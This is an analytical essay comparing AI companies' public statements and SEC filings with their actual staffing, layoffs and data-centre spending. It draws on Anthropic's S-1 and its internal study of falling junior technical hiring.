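The filing's warnings about jobs are much milder than Amodei's. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic treats displacement, like the other social harms in the document, as something that might become a cost to the company. But a prospectus is meant to disclose risks to investors, and a law office with fewer trainees doesn't hurt Anthropic's shareholders unless it leads to regulation, lawsuits or lost customers. The milder wording is therefore poor evidence that Amodei has changed his mind or never believed his forecast.

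Anthropic sounded more urgent about automated research in its November 2 amendment to the S-1 than it had in June. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found new wording among the risk factors. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), reports that Anthropic also admitted it had previously noticed a large speed-up in its research only after it happened. Anthropic added that no existing model had crossed the threshold, though it was still assessing the data.

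IT之家 also gives the sceptics' view that an S-1 is partly an advertisement, and that a company might claim to be close to self-improving AI to sell shares. Anthropic gains if investors believe such a claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", or having AI develop AI, as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

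However, the law makes part of this claim hard to fake. The phrase "our internal estimates indicate" refers to documents that a court could order Anthropic to produce. If no such estimates existed, buyers of the shares could sue without having to prove intent. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's staff made the estimates, though the estimates could still be wrong. The words "may" and "imminently" do not commit the company to a date.

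The wording also appeared only a week after the original filing. A sentence that a company adds on a known date, under threat of liability, is more informative than the standard warnings that every company prints. Anyone can find such additions by comparing successive versions of an S-1, and by mid-November Anthropic had filed its third amendment, *S-1/A-3*.

Anthropic's warning that it might fail to retain key staff, which Ortutay counts among the mundane risks, is one of those standard paragraphs. A company would include it whether it expected to need half as many people in two years or twice as many. The warning is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic expects to replace its researchers soon, and it should barely change a forecast of hiring.

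Anthropic came closer to a plan for its own staff when it described how it will develop models. According to IT之家, the company intends to keep people involved in research for the foreseeable future and is considering a policy change so that humans always control the development of its most advanced models. These plans rule out a laboratory with no staff, but they don't specify how many employees it would have, since fifty people or five thousand could supervise the work. The filing does give a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

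Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warned that opponents in court could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI. After a listing, shareholders will be able to compare every interview with the latest filing and sue if they conflict. Executives' public remarks will therefore probably move towards the cautious language of the filings. If Amodei then says less in public, forecasters should be careful about concluding that he is less worried.

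### A listed developer's annual report

Since 2020, the SEC has required listed companies to report in their annual 10-K how many people they employ and any measures or objectives they use to manage their workforce, where this information matters to an understanding of the business. The rule doesn't define those measures, so a company can leave out the share of its staff who are junior, its contractors and the number of jobs it chose not to fill.

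Microsoft publishes more than the minimum by dividing its headcount by function. Its report for the year to June 2025 gave a total of about 228,000, the same as a year earlier. About 80,000 of those people worked in product research and development, down from 81,000. Readers can use this breakdown to check claims about AI and engineers against the number of engineers, which they couldn't do with a company-wide total. The figures are rounded to the nearest thousand, and they don't show whether Microsoft would have employed more developers without AI.

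Microsoft's warnings resemble Anthropic's. Microsoft tells investors that its business depends on attracting and retaining talented employees, and it lists employment among the subjects on which its AI products could cause controversy and damage its reputation. The filing doesn't predict how much AI will affect other people's jobs. Suleyman made his forecast about office work in a newspaper interview. Almost everything a forecaster can learn about either company's staff from its filing is in the numbers.

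### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies also report to the government when they dismiss many people at once. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with at least 50 workers in the state. In March 2025 it added a box to its WARN form for companies to tick if technological innovation or automation caused the layoff. Companies that tick it must also name the technology.

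The best-known public count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It adds up the cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. For 2025 it counted 1,206,374 cuts, of which employers attributed 54,836, or 4.5%, to AI. October accounted for 31,039 of the AI cuts, so the annual figure depends heavily on a few large announcements.

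In New York, by contrast, Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the automation checkbox was added to the form, and that none had ticked it.

If each of the 160 companies had a 4.5% chance of ticking the box, to match Challenger's share, about seven would have done so, and the chance of none doing so would be less than one in a thousand. But Challenger's figure is a share of jobs, not companies, and a few very large employers may account for most of those jobs. If only 1% of the companies filing notices had cut jobs because of AI, there would still be about a 20% chance that none ticked the box. The lack of ticks is therefore strong evidence of a mismatch only if AI-related layoffs are spread over many employers.

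One explanation for a mismatch is that executives overstate AI's role in public. Investors may see a layoff as progress if AI is the reason, but as trouble if the reason is weak sales or past overhiring. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its message to staff stressed how transformative AI was. Two days later, Jassy told analysts that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to company culture. The confidential surveys also support this explanation, since few of the executives Yotzov and colleagues questioned reported any effect of AI on their headcount.

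The other explanation is that companies avoid admitting automation on a form. Ticking the box does not benefit a company, and it invites attention from unions, journalists and legislators. An employer can also tell itself that the cause was a reorganisation, even if AI made the reorganisation possible. The New York Fed's surveys give some support to this explanation. In August 2026, 4% of AI-using service firms in the region reported AI-related layoffs. Most firms lay off nobody in a given half-year, so the share must be higher among firms that did lay people off. Some of these layoffs would have been too small to require a WARN notice, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

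Both accounts could be true of the same company. A firm that lays off 500 people to help pay for data centres can tell reporters that AI is the reason and still leave the automation box empty, because no machine has taken over the work. Velastegui's remark that layoffs can offset the cost of AI describes this case. A forecaster can check what happened to the jobs afterwards to see which explanation fits. If the company advertises the same roles within a year, or pays contractors to do them, AI did not replace the people. If the work continues with fewer people and no new contractors, the empty box was probably wrong.

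In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they left unfilled because of it. The number of unfilled jobs is the most valuable of these figures, since UK executives expected most of their reductions to come from hiring fewer people, which WARN notices don't record. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because a company can count layoffs from its payroll but has to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI. Companies would also have an incentive to estimate low, since they would be reporting to a regulator.

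## Announced and actual capital spending

Spending on data centres is much easier to check than the number of jobs a company chose not to fill. Large listed companies publish guidance (a figure or range for their future results or spending) and later report what they spent. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a total of about $730 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them.

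### First announcements and outcomes

The table gives each company's first announcement for the year, its revisions, and the outcome or most recent plan. The last column compares that figure with the first announcement, using the midpoint of any range.

| Company and year | First announcement | Revisions | Outcome or later plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $75bn (Feb) | $85bn (Jul), $91–93bn (Oct) | $91.4bn | +22% |
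| Amazon, 2025 | about $105bn (Feb) | about $118bn (Jul), $125bn (Oct) | $128bn | +22% |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65bn (Jan) | $64–72bn (Apr), $66–72bn (Jul), $70–72bn (Oct) | $72.2bn | +16% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $80bn (Jan) | none | $88.2bn | +10% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $175–185bn (Feb) | $180–190bn (Apr) | $195–205bn (Jul) | +11% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $200bn (Feb) | $220bn (Jul) | $220bn (Oct) | +10% |
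| Meta, 2026 | $115–135bn (Jan) | $125–145bn (Apr), $130–145bn (Jul) | $135–145bn (Oct) | +12% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $190bn (Apr) | $175bn (Jul) | $170bn (Oct) | −11% |

Two of the 2025 starting figures need care. Amazon gave a quarterly rate in February and again in July, so the table shows the full-year equivalents. Microsoft's $80 billion, which Fortune (2025) attributed to its president Brad Smith, covered only AI data centres, while the $88.2 billion covers all capital spending. Smith also gave the figure halfway through the company's fiscal year, which ends in June, so he already knew roughly what it had spent in the first half.

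The other three companies all spent 16% to 22% more in 2025 than they first announced. Alphabet was still raising its 2025 range in late October (Reuters, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025). The same companies have raised their 2026 plans by 10% to 12%. Amazon kept its $220 billion figure in October (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026), and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion (Gerut, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

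Microsoft also underestimated its spending, though it forecast a trend rather than a figure. In January 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that capital spending would grow more slowly in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. By October 2025 Microsoft expected faster growth. The four quarters to June 2026 add up to $145.3 billion, a rise of 65%, compared with 58% the year before.

### Why Microsoft's figure fell

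Most of the fall in Microsoft's 2026 capital spending plan comes from an accounting change. Companies count finance leases, which work like buying a building on credit, as capital spending, but not operating leases, which work like paying rent. Under US rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a data centre that will last 15 years covers all of its life. In July 2026 Microsoft decided that its data centres would last 25 years, so the same lease now covers 60% and no longer counts as capital spending.

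Microsoft said that this took its estimate from $190 billion to about $175 billion and that its plans were otherwise unchanged. The real reduction is therefore the last $5 billion, or about 3%. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the company spent $45.2 billion between July and September, after forecasting more than $50 billion. Hood cited late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, according to the article.

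Capital spending leaves out much of what Microsoft has promised to pay. By the end of June 2026, the company had signed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun, according to its 10-K as cited by the newsletter techstock01 in *Microsoft*.

Higher spending also doesn't always buy more computing. When Microsoft first gave its $190 billion figure, it said that about $25 billion came from higher component prices. Without the increase, the plan would have been about $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15%.

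### Whether the errors run one way

Seven of the eight first announcements were too low, but one surge in demand could have produced all seven errors, because the four companies sell to many of the same customers and buy chips from the same few suppliers. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of habitual underestimation than seven independent errors would be. Meta's guidance for 2023 was too high. In October 2022 it planned to spend $34–39 billion, but after a fall in its share price and several rounds of cuts it spent $28.1 billion, 23% below the midpoint.

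Caution may explain some of the pattern, since a finance chief would rather raise a spending plan than lower one. Analysts don't seem to allow for this. According to S&P Global (2026), they expected Alphabet to spend $179.3 billion in 2026 just before it raised its range in April, and $187.8 billion before it raised the range again in July. The first forecast was almost exactly the midpoint of Alphabet's range at the time, and the second was $2.8 billion above the midpoint of $185 billion.

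The announcements can still be tested by comparing them with forecasts made without them. Alphabet's spending grew 63% in 2024, from $32.3 billion to $52.5 billion. The same growth in 2025 would have given about $86 billion, which was closer to the outcome than Alphabet's own forecast of $75 billion. For 2026 the announcement did much better. Analysts had expected $115–120 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026), and repeating the previous year's growth would have given about $159 billion. The midpoint of Alphabet's first range was $180 billion, and the midpoint in July was $200 billion, so the first announcement closed about three-quarters of the gap between analysts' expectations and the July plan.

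Vaguer statements about the following year have a mixed record. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in October 2025 that spending would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025, PPC Land reported. Spending rose by about $33 billion in 2025, and the October plan implies a rise of about $68 billion in 2026. Hood's prediction of slower growth at Microsoft, made nine months before Li's, proved wrong within the year.

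These errors are small compared with those in the hiring plans that executives give central banks. Adding 10% to the four companies' early 2026 spending plans would have given a close estimate for three of them.

### Spending, commitments and partnerships

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing, so their largest plans appear as contracts instead of capital spending. News reports often add together three things that differ in how easily a company can back out:

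- Spending is money a company has already paid, or an asset already on its books.
- A binding commitment is a contract that obliges the company to pay later, often whether or not it uses what it ordered.
- An announced partnership may be no more than a letter of intent, which either side can usually drop at little cost.

Herrera reports that Anthropic's contract with Microsoft requires it to pay at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. That averages a little under $7 billion a year.

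Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing very quickly.

Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is less costly to it than the figure suggests, because its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic could not pay, and its suppliers would have to renegotiate or join the other creditors. Once the commitments are large enough that failure would bankrupt the company, another $100 billion puts little more of the shareholders' money at risk. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects growth, but doubling their size would not double the strength of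 that evidence.

OpenAI's announced agreement with Microsoft quickly became a contract. In October 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Three months later Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed business that it had not yet delivered, up from $392 billion, and said that about 45% of it, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI.

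In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres drawing ten gigawatts of power. That November, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 it instead invested $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round, $70 billion less than the maximum announced five months earlier.

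OpenAI also appears to have reduced its overall plans. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030, or about $120 billion a year over five years. Timing may explain some of the difference, because spending under such contracts usually starts low and rises. But the larger figure also included looser agreements, which are easier to drop than firm contracts.

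Some of the tech giants' spending also depends on the AI laboratories' promises. Microsoft builds data centres partly because OpenAI has ordered capacity, so treating OpenAI's orders and Microsoft's spending as separate signs of confidence counts some of the same demand twice. Some suppliers also help to pay for their customers' orders. Nvidia invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft has a stake in Anthropic, on which it recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter to June 2026. But nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that don't develop leading AI models.

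### Spending as evidence of belief

Spending on this scale is a costly signal, because a company that expected little demand for AI would lose far more from the spending than it could gain by looking ambitious. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026. The company spent $42.4 billion more than that on its investments, whereas a year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading after it published those results. Li found that investors reward companies for talking about AI, so a plan that costs a company cash and may lower its share price is better evidence of sincerity than talk is.

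This evidence suggests that executives sincerely expect customers to pay for a great deal of computing. Customers can use it to replace staff, but also to make advertisements, run search engines or give existing staff better tools. On Microsoft's January 2026 call, its finance chief said that new chips go first to products such as the company's Copilot assistants, then to research, with the remainder serving Azure customers. None of these uses requires Microsoft to employ fewer people. Amazon's $220 billion does include robots, D'Innocenzio notes, and those could reduce the need for warehouse staff. But the total also covers satellites and chips, so an outsider can't tell from it how much automation Amazon plans for itself.

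A company can also spend heavily without thinking that large-scale automation is likely. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will be worth $50 billion if AI takes over much office work, but nothing if it doesn't. An executive who thinks there is a 25% chance of that happening would value the centre at $12.5 billion and build it. It would be wrong to infer from this that the executive expects mass automation, since they think there is a 75% chance that it won't happen.

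Rivalry further lowers the confidence a company needs before it builds. If Amazon ran short of capacity and permanently lost customers to a competitor, it would lose more than the immediate sales. Jassy made a version of this argument in October, saying that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing, according to 鲍. Companies may also build because they can easily get money. That explanation fits 2025, when the four could largely pay from their own profits, better than it fits late 2026. Gerut reports that Meta, whose spending also exceeded the cash it brought in last quarter, plans a new class of stock to help fund its AI work.

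The simplest explanation for the spending is that customers have already ordered the computing. Microsoft has said on every earnings call since October 2025 that customers want more computing than it can supply. About two-thirds of its recent capital spending has gone on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, which it would have little reason to buy years early. Its spending on buildings is better evidence of its long-term expectations, because it expects to earn money from them for 15 years or more. But heavy use of its data centres doesn't show whether customers are cutting jobs.

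### Staff cuts that pay for infrastructure

Some companies have themselves linked AI spending to staff cuts. In April 2026 Meta told employees that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments. Meta reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier.

Cutting 8,000 employees would save Meta little compared with its capital spending. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, a generous assumption, the cut would save $3.2 billion a year. At $140 billion a year, Meta spends that much on capital projects in a little over eight days.

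The cut makes more sense as a way to protect profit. A company spreads the expense of a chip over the years the chip will be in use. If Meta spreads $10 billion of equipment over six years, its annual expenses rise by about $1.7 billion, or the cost of some 4,200 employees at the same $400,000 each. Meta (2026) told investors in July that it still expected a higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025. To meet that forecast while its equipment expenses rise, it has to sell more or spend less on something else, and payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce within a year.

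That is a budget effect, and Meta would face the same pressure if it had spent the money on anything else. In August 2026 it agreed a settlement with US states over the harm its products do to teenagers, and the $10 billion charge reduced its third-quarter operating profit from $22.9 billion to $13 billion. If Meta had dismissed staff to make up for the settlement, nobody would have attributed the job losses to automation.

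When a company cuts jobs to pay for chips, the work may stop. Gerut reports that Meta is moving money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, to AI. If fewer engineers build headsets as a result, Meta will make fewer headsets or make them more slowly, but AI will not have replaced those engineers.

A company can cut jobs because of both budget pressure and automation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2026 that one talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams, so Meta may have cut some of the 8,000 jobs because AI made them unnecessary. If Meta hires for similar work again once its revenue catches up with its spending, that would suggest the cuts came more from budget pressure than from automation.

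Microsoft's conduct looks similar, but the company has not made the same connection. Its headcount fell 2%, or about 4,600 people, in the year to June 2026, and it offered some staff voluntary retirement at an expected cost of $900 million. On the April call Hood attributed the decline to working with "pace and agility", and she forecast another fall over the following year, which can be checked in mid-2027. Microsoft's operating expenses still rose 10% in the quarter to June, mainly because of computing, staff and data for research. The company was spending less on some employees and more on machines and AI specialists, which could reflect a budget effect, automation or an ordinary reorganisation.

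## Anthropic's statements and its own staffing

Anthropic has published figures on its headcount, how junior its staff are, and how much of their work AI does, so outsiders can compare its executives' statements with its staffing unusually closely. Of these three, Microsoft's filings give only headcount. Anthropic's researchers released a study of the company's workforce on October 16, 2026. Ten days later the company filed its S-1, which gives its headcount and personnel costs.

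### What Amodei and Clark said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. In an essay that month he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

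Amodei then changed his tone twice in two months, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*. In May 2026 he took a softer line, saying that the last 10% of a job expands once AI does the rest. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. The June remarks count against the theory that he softened his forecasts to prepare for a share sale, because he made them after Anthropic announced its draft S-1 on June 1.

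Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine *Reason* that the company was hiring more people "with lots and lots of experience" because "the returns on intuition" had risen, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now does much of that work. The Decoder's headline goes further than Clark's quoted words, which don't rule out hiring juniors.

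| Speaker and date | Statement | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast about the economy | Wrong on timing |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | Forecast about the economy | Open until May 2030, with no rise in unemployment so far |
| Amodei, October 2025 | AI already writes 90% of code at Anthropic | Report on the firm | Probably true of some teams only |
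| Amodei, January 2026 | AI might do most or all software engineering in six to twelve months | Forecast about the economy | Open until January 2027, but unlikely |
| Amodei, May 2026 | The work left to people expands | Forecast about the economy | Fits Anthropic so far, but has no date |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss may be intrinsic to AI | Forecast about the economy | Too vague to check |
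| Clark, to *Reason* | Anthropic is hiring more very experienced people | Report on the firm | Fits the company's hiring records |

In these statements, neither man said how many people Anthropic would employ or that it would stop hiring any group. A forecaster who used them to predict the company's staffing had to make that inference independently.

### The dispute over 90% of code

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), The Guardian wrote that neither Amodei's 90% forecast about code nor his forecast about entry-level jobs came true. It is too early to say that about jobs, since Amodei allowed up to five years. Whether the code forecast came true depends on whose code he meant.

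Amodei did not limit his March 2025 forecast to Anthropic, so the natural test is programming in general. When his six months ended in September 2025, Google was reporting that AI wrote about 50% of its code, even though it had its own coding models and strong reason to use them. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When his interviewer pressed him, he said it was true of many teams but not all.

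A later figure from Anthropic makes it unlikely that the 90% applied to the whole company in 2025. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into production (the code its products run on), according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. If the share had been 90% the previous October, it would have had to fall while the models improved. Amodei probably meant the heaviest users, or was including code that engineers write for a single analysis and throw away.

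The forecast was still useful to anyone who allowed for some delay. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Even tenfold growth from 4% would have brought that share to only 40% by May 2026. Amodei's forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 was much closer to the actual share.

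The share of code written by AI did not indicate the number of engineers, and Amodei did not say it did. In the October interview he said that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code may need as many engineers as before, or more, because each one achieves more. Other people have still treated the share of code as a claim about staff. State of AI was correcting a widely shared post that had misreported 80% of Anthropic's code as 80% of its engineers.

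### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records with logs of AI use, measures of output in several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' scorecards. It also draws on interviews with 17 employees. All four authors work for Anthropic, and they argue that the company "could be a leading indicator" of what AI will do to hiring elsewhere. An earlier Anthropic study, from August 2025, relied more on what staff reported in a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and in 53 interviews.

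The main finding is that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's hires in technical departments between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. The share of staff moves more slowly because it includes everyone hired earlier. 박 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary of the study, that only 6% of the company's technical job postings were for juniors by the end of the period. In non-technical departments the junior share barely changed, staying at about 26% of hires and 25% of staff.

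In January 2026, the Anthropic teams that used Claude most began discussing whether the company still needed as many junior technical staff. They had found that they could leave much of the coding and bug-hunting to Claude. One employee said that for performance engineers, who make software run faster, Claude's help "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams had made junior positions a lower priority.

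In a survey that month, most managers said AI had led them to hire for different skills. Roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software, reported that AI had reduced their hiring. Like executives' answers to the central banks, these are estimates that personnel records cannot confirm.

In scorecards from thousands of interviews since 2024, interviewers increasingly mention autonomy and judgement, and put less emphasis on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a task. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that this hurts juniors in particular because companies usually give junior engineers well-defined tasks, which agents can now do, and rely on senior engineers to decide what needs doing.

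Some of the simpler technical work has also moved to people outside the technical departments. According to 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a salesperson told the researchers that he had built a data dashboard in three or four hours, a task that would once have been far beyond him. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that non-technical employees each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. A junior developer might once have done some of this work, though many of the dashboards would probably never have been built.

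### Six agent hours for every human hour

Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees, and 19 for every hour in the research organisation. They counted only sessions that an employee had started and was directing, added up the time of each sub-agent (an agent started by the first one), and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They estimated employees' hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

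Three agents that each work for an hour therefore count as three hours, as 爱范儿 explains. At a ratio of six to one, 100 employees working a total of 4,000 hours a week would have 24,000 agent hours, or 240 each. A week has only 168 hours, so on average more than one agent per employee would be running at any time, day or night.

The ratio may be too high, because many employees probably work more than 40 hours a week and shorter waits seem to stay in the count. It may also be too low, because it leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. When the researchers included those, agents had already passed the human total in March 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

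Agent hours also can't be converted into workers, because an agent may take an hour on something a person could do in ten minutes, or ten minutes on something that would take a person a day. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The study's evidence on attention suggests why Anthropic still needs so many people. Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that an interactive session spends about 80% of its time waiting for a person to respond. The researchers also estimated that, at 250 words a minute, reading everything the agents write in a week would take 12 hours for a marketing employee, 43 hours for someone in finance and 424 hours for an engineer or researcher. Engineers can't read it all, so they must choose what to check, and a mistake in that choice can ruin the rest of the work, as in Gans and Goldfarb's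 model of linked tasks.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. An automatic classification of 2,000 one-line summaries of conversations with Claude showed that the share devoted to such work, which the study calls "meta-work", had risen from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny describes this as 22% of employees' time, but the figure is a share of conversations, and employees also do a lot of work outside them. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

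### Engineers who adopted agents and those who did not

Wilmers and colleagues estimated what the agents added by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their statistical model gives each engineer and each calendar month its own constant, which extends the firm fixed effects in Li's work on earnings calls.

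Suppose one engineer writes 400 lines of code a week before adopting agents and 900 afterwards, while a colleague who never adopts them goes from 400 to 600 over the same months. The model attributes the colleague's gain of 200 lines to changes that affected everybody, such as a new product deadline. It subtracts that from the first engineer's gain of 500 and attributes the remaining 300 to the agents.

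Adopters added much more code than this comparison would otherwise predict. The researchers also checked the code's quality by comparing what agents wrote with what the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both at similar rates. But engineers choose which jobs to give an agent, and if they give it the easier ones, similar rates don't show that it would do as well on the rest.

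The authors warn that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer might start using agents after joining a project that needs a lot of new code, and would have written more code even without them. The 74 others are also an odd comparison group, since by 2026 an Anthropic engineer who avoids agents probably has an unusual job. Zhou calls the comparison a controlled experiment, but the engineers were not randomly assigned to use agents.

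Engineers across Anthropic made about five times as many commits each in mid-2026 as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code doesn't necessarily mean "better code or business impact", and Chen and Stratton's data from other firms support this warning. Anthropic's lawyers also processed more contracts, and its sales staff closed more deals each. The increase in deals is particularly hard to credit to AI tools because demand for Claude was rising fast at the time.

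The adopter comparison measures the output of existing engineers and doesn't test whether agents reduced junior hiring. The evidence that they did comes from the timing, the managers' answers, the interviews and a comparison between jobs. According to 腾讯科技, the number of junior staff grew more slowly in jobs where employees gave Claude more complex work. This is consistent with AI reducing junior hiring, but hiring for those jobs might also have shifted toward senior recruits for other reasons.

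### Headcount and personnel costs

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. The share in technical jobs fell from 61% to 56% as the company grew, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Combining the study's percentages with the employee totals gives an estimate of how many juniors the company employs. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they assume that the study's earlier and later percentages applied on the two dates in the S-1.

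| | End of 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 940 | 5,300 |
| Technical staff | 570 | 2,970 |
| Junior technical staff | 120 | 415 |

Anthropic therefore employs more than three times as many junior technical staff as it did, even though their share has fallen by a third. If the share had stayed at 21%, the company would employ about 620. Bot Mutiny's summary, that "headcount dropped from about 21% to 14%", could easily lead readers to think the company had cut junior engineers.

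The number of juniors hired each month may not have changed much either. Wilmers and colleagues report that the company tripled in size in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the company had about 1,800 employees in September 2025, and its growth would have risen from about 90 people a month earlier in 2025 to about 290 a month afterward. The junior share of hires fell to a third of its earlier level, but total hires roughly tripled. However, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put the staff at 3,000 in late 2025. If that figure is right, hiring was fastest that autumn, and the number of juniors hired each month has since fallen by perhaps a quarter.

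Anthropic's personnel expenses came to $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, almost six times as much as a year earlier, EconoTimes reported. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gives the monthly cost per employee, but "wages" is misleading because Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase to pay in shares and only $510 million to pay in cash. Personnel costs grew about twice as fast as headcount, which could reflect more senior recruits or a rise in the value of the shares. These totals don't separate the two.

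Personnel costs nevertheless fell from about 46% of revenue to 19%, because sales grew fourteenfold. Trailing twelve-month revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to $6.6 million in September 2026. Wilmers and colleagues also calculated that Anthropic's revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times Google's in 2003 and Meta's in 2009.

Much of that gap reflects what Anthropic sells. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue and nearly three times its personnel costs. Google and Meta sold advertising that needed much less equipment per dollar of sales. Subtracting Anthropic's computing costs from its revenue cuts its advantage by about half, without adjusting for the two older companies' own equipment costs.

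### Rival explanations for the fall in junior hiring

Rapid growth probably doesn't explain the shift towards experienced recruits in Anthropic's technical departments. A team that doubles in a few months has little time to train beginners, but the non-technical departments grew even faster, and their junior share hardly changed.

The shift towards sales, finance and recruiting staff can't explain the fall, because the 27% and 9% are shares of technical hires only. The shift does affect how to interpret the company's total headcount. Hochstein understood the study to mean that non-engineers were a shrinking part of the company, but Token Runner's figures suggest they were a growing part.

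A preference for senior people is a more serious alternative explanation. In November 2024, before Claude Code existed, Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring and had "focused on senior hires from top companies", according to Contrary Research. Anthropic also became a much more attractive employer over the next two years. A company that can choose among experienced engineers from Google and Meta may hire fewer graduates even if AI has replaced none of their work. The stable junior share in other departments doesn't rule this out, because an AI laboratory's fame may attract more senior engineers than senior accountants.

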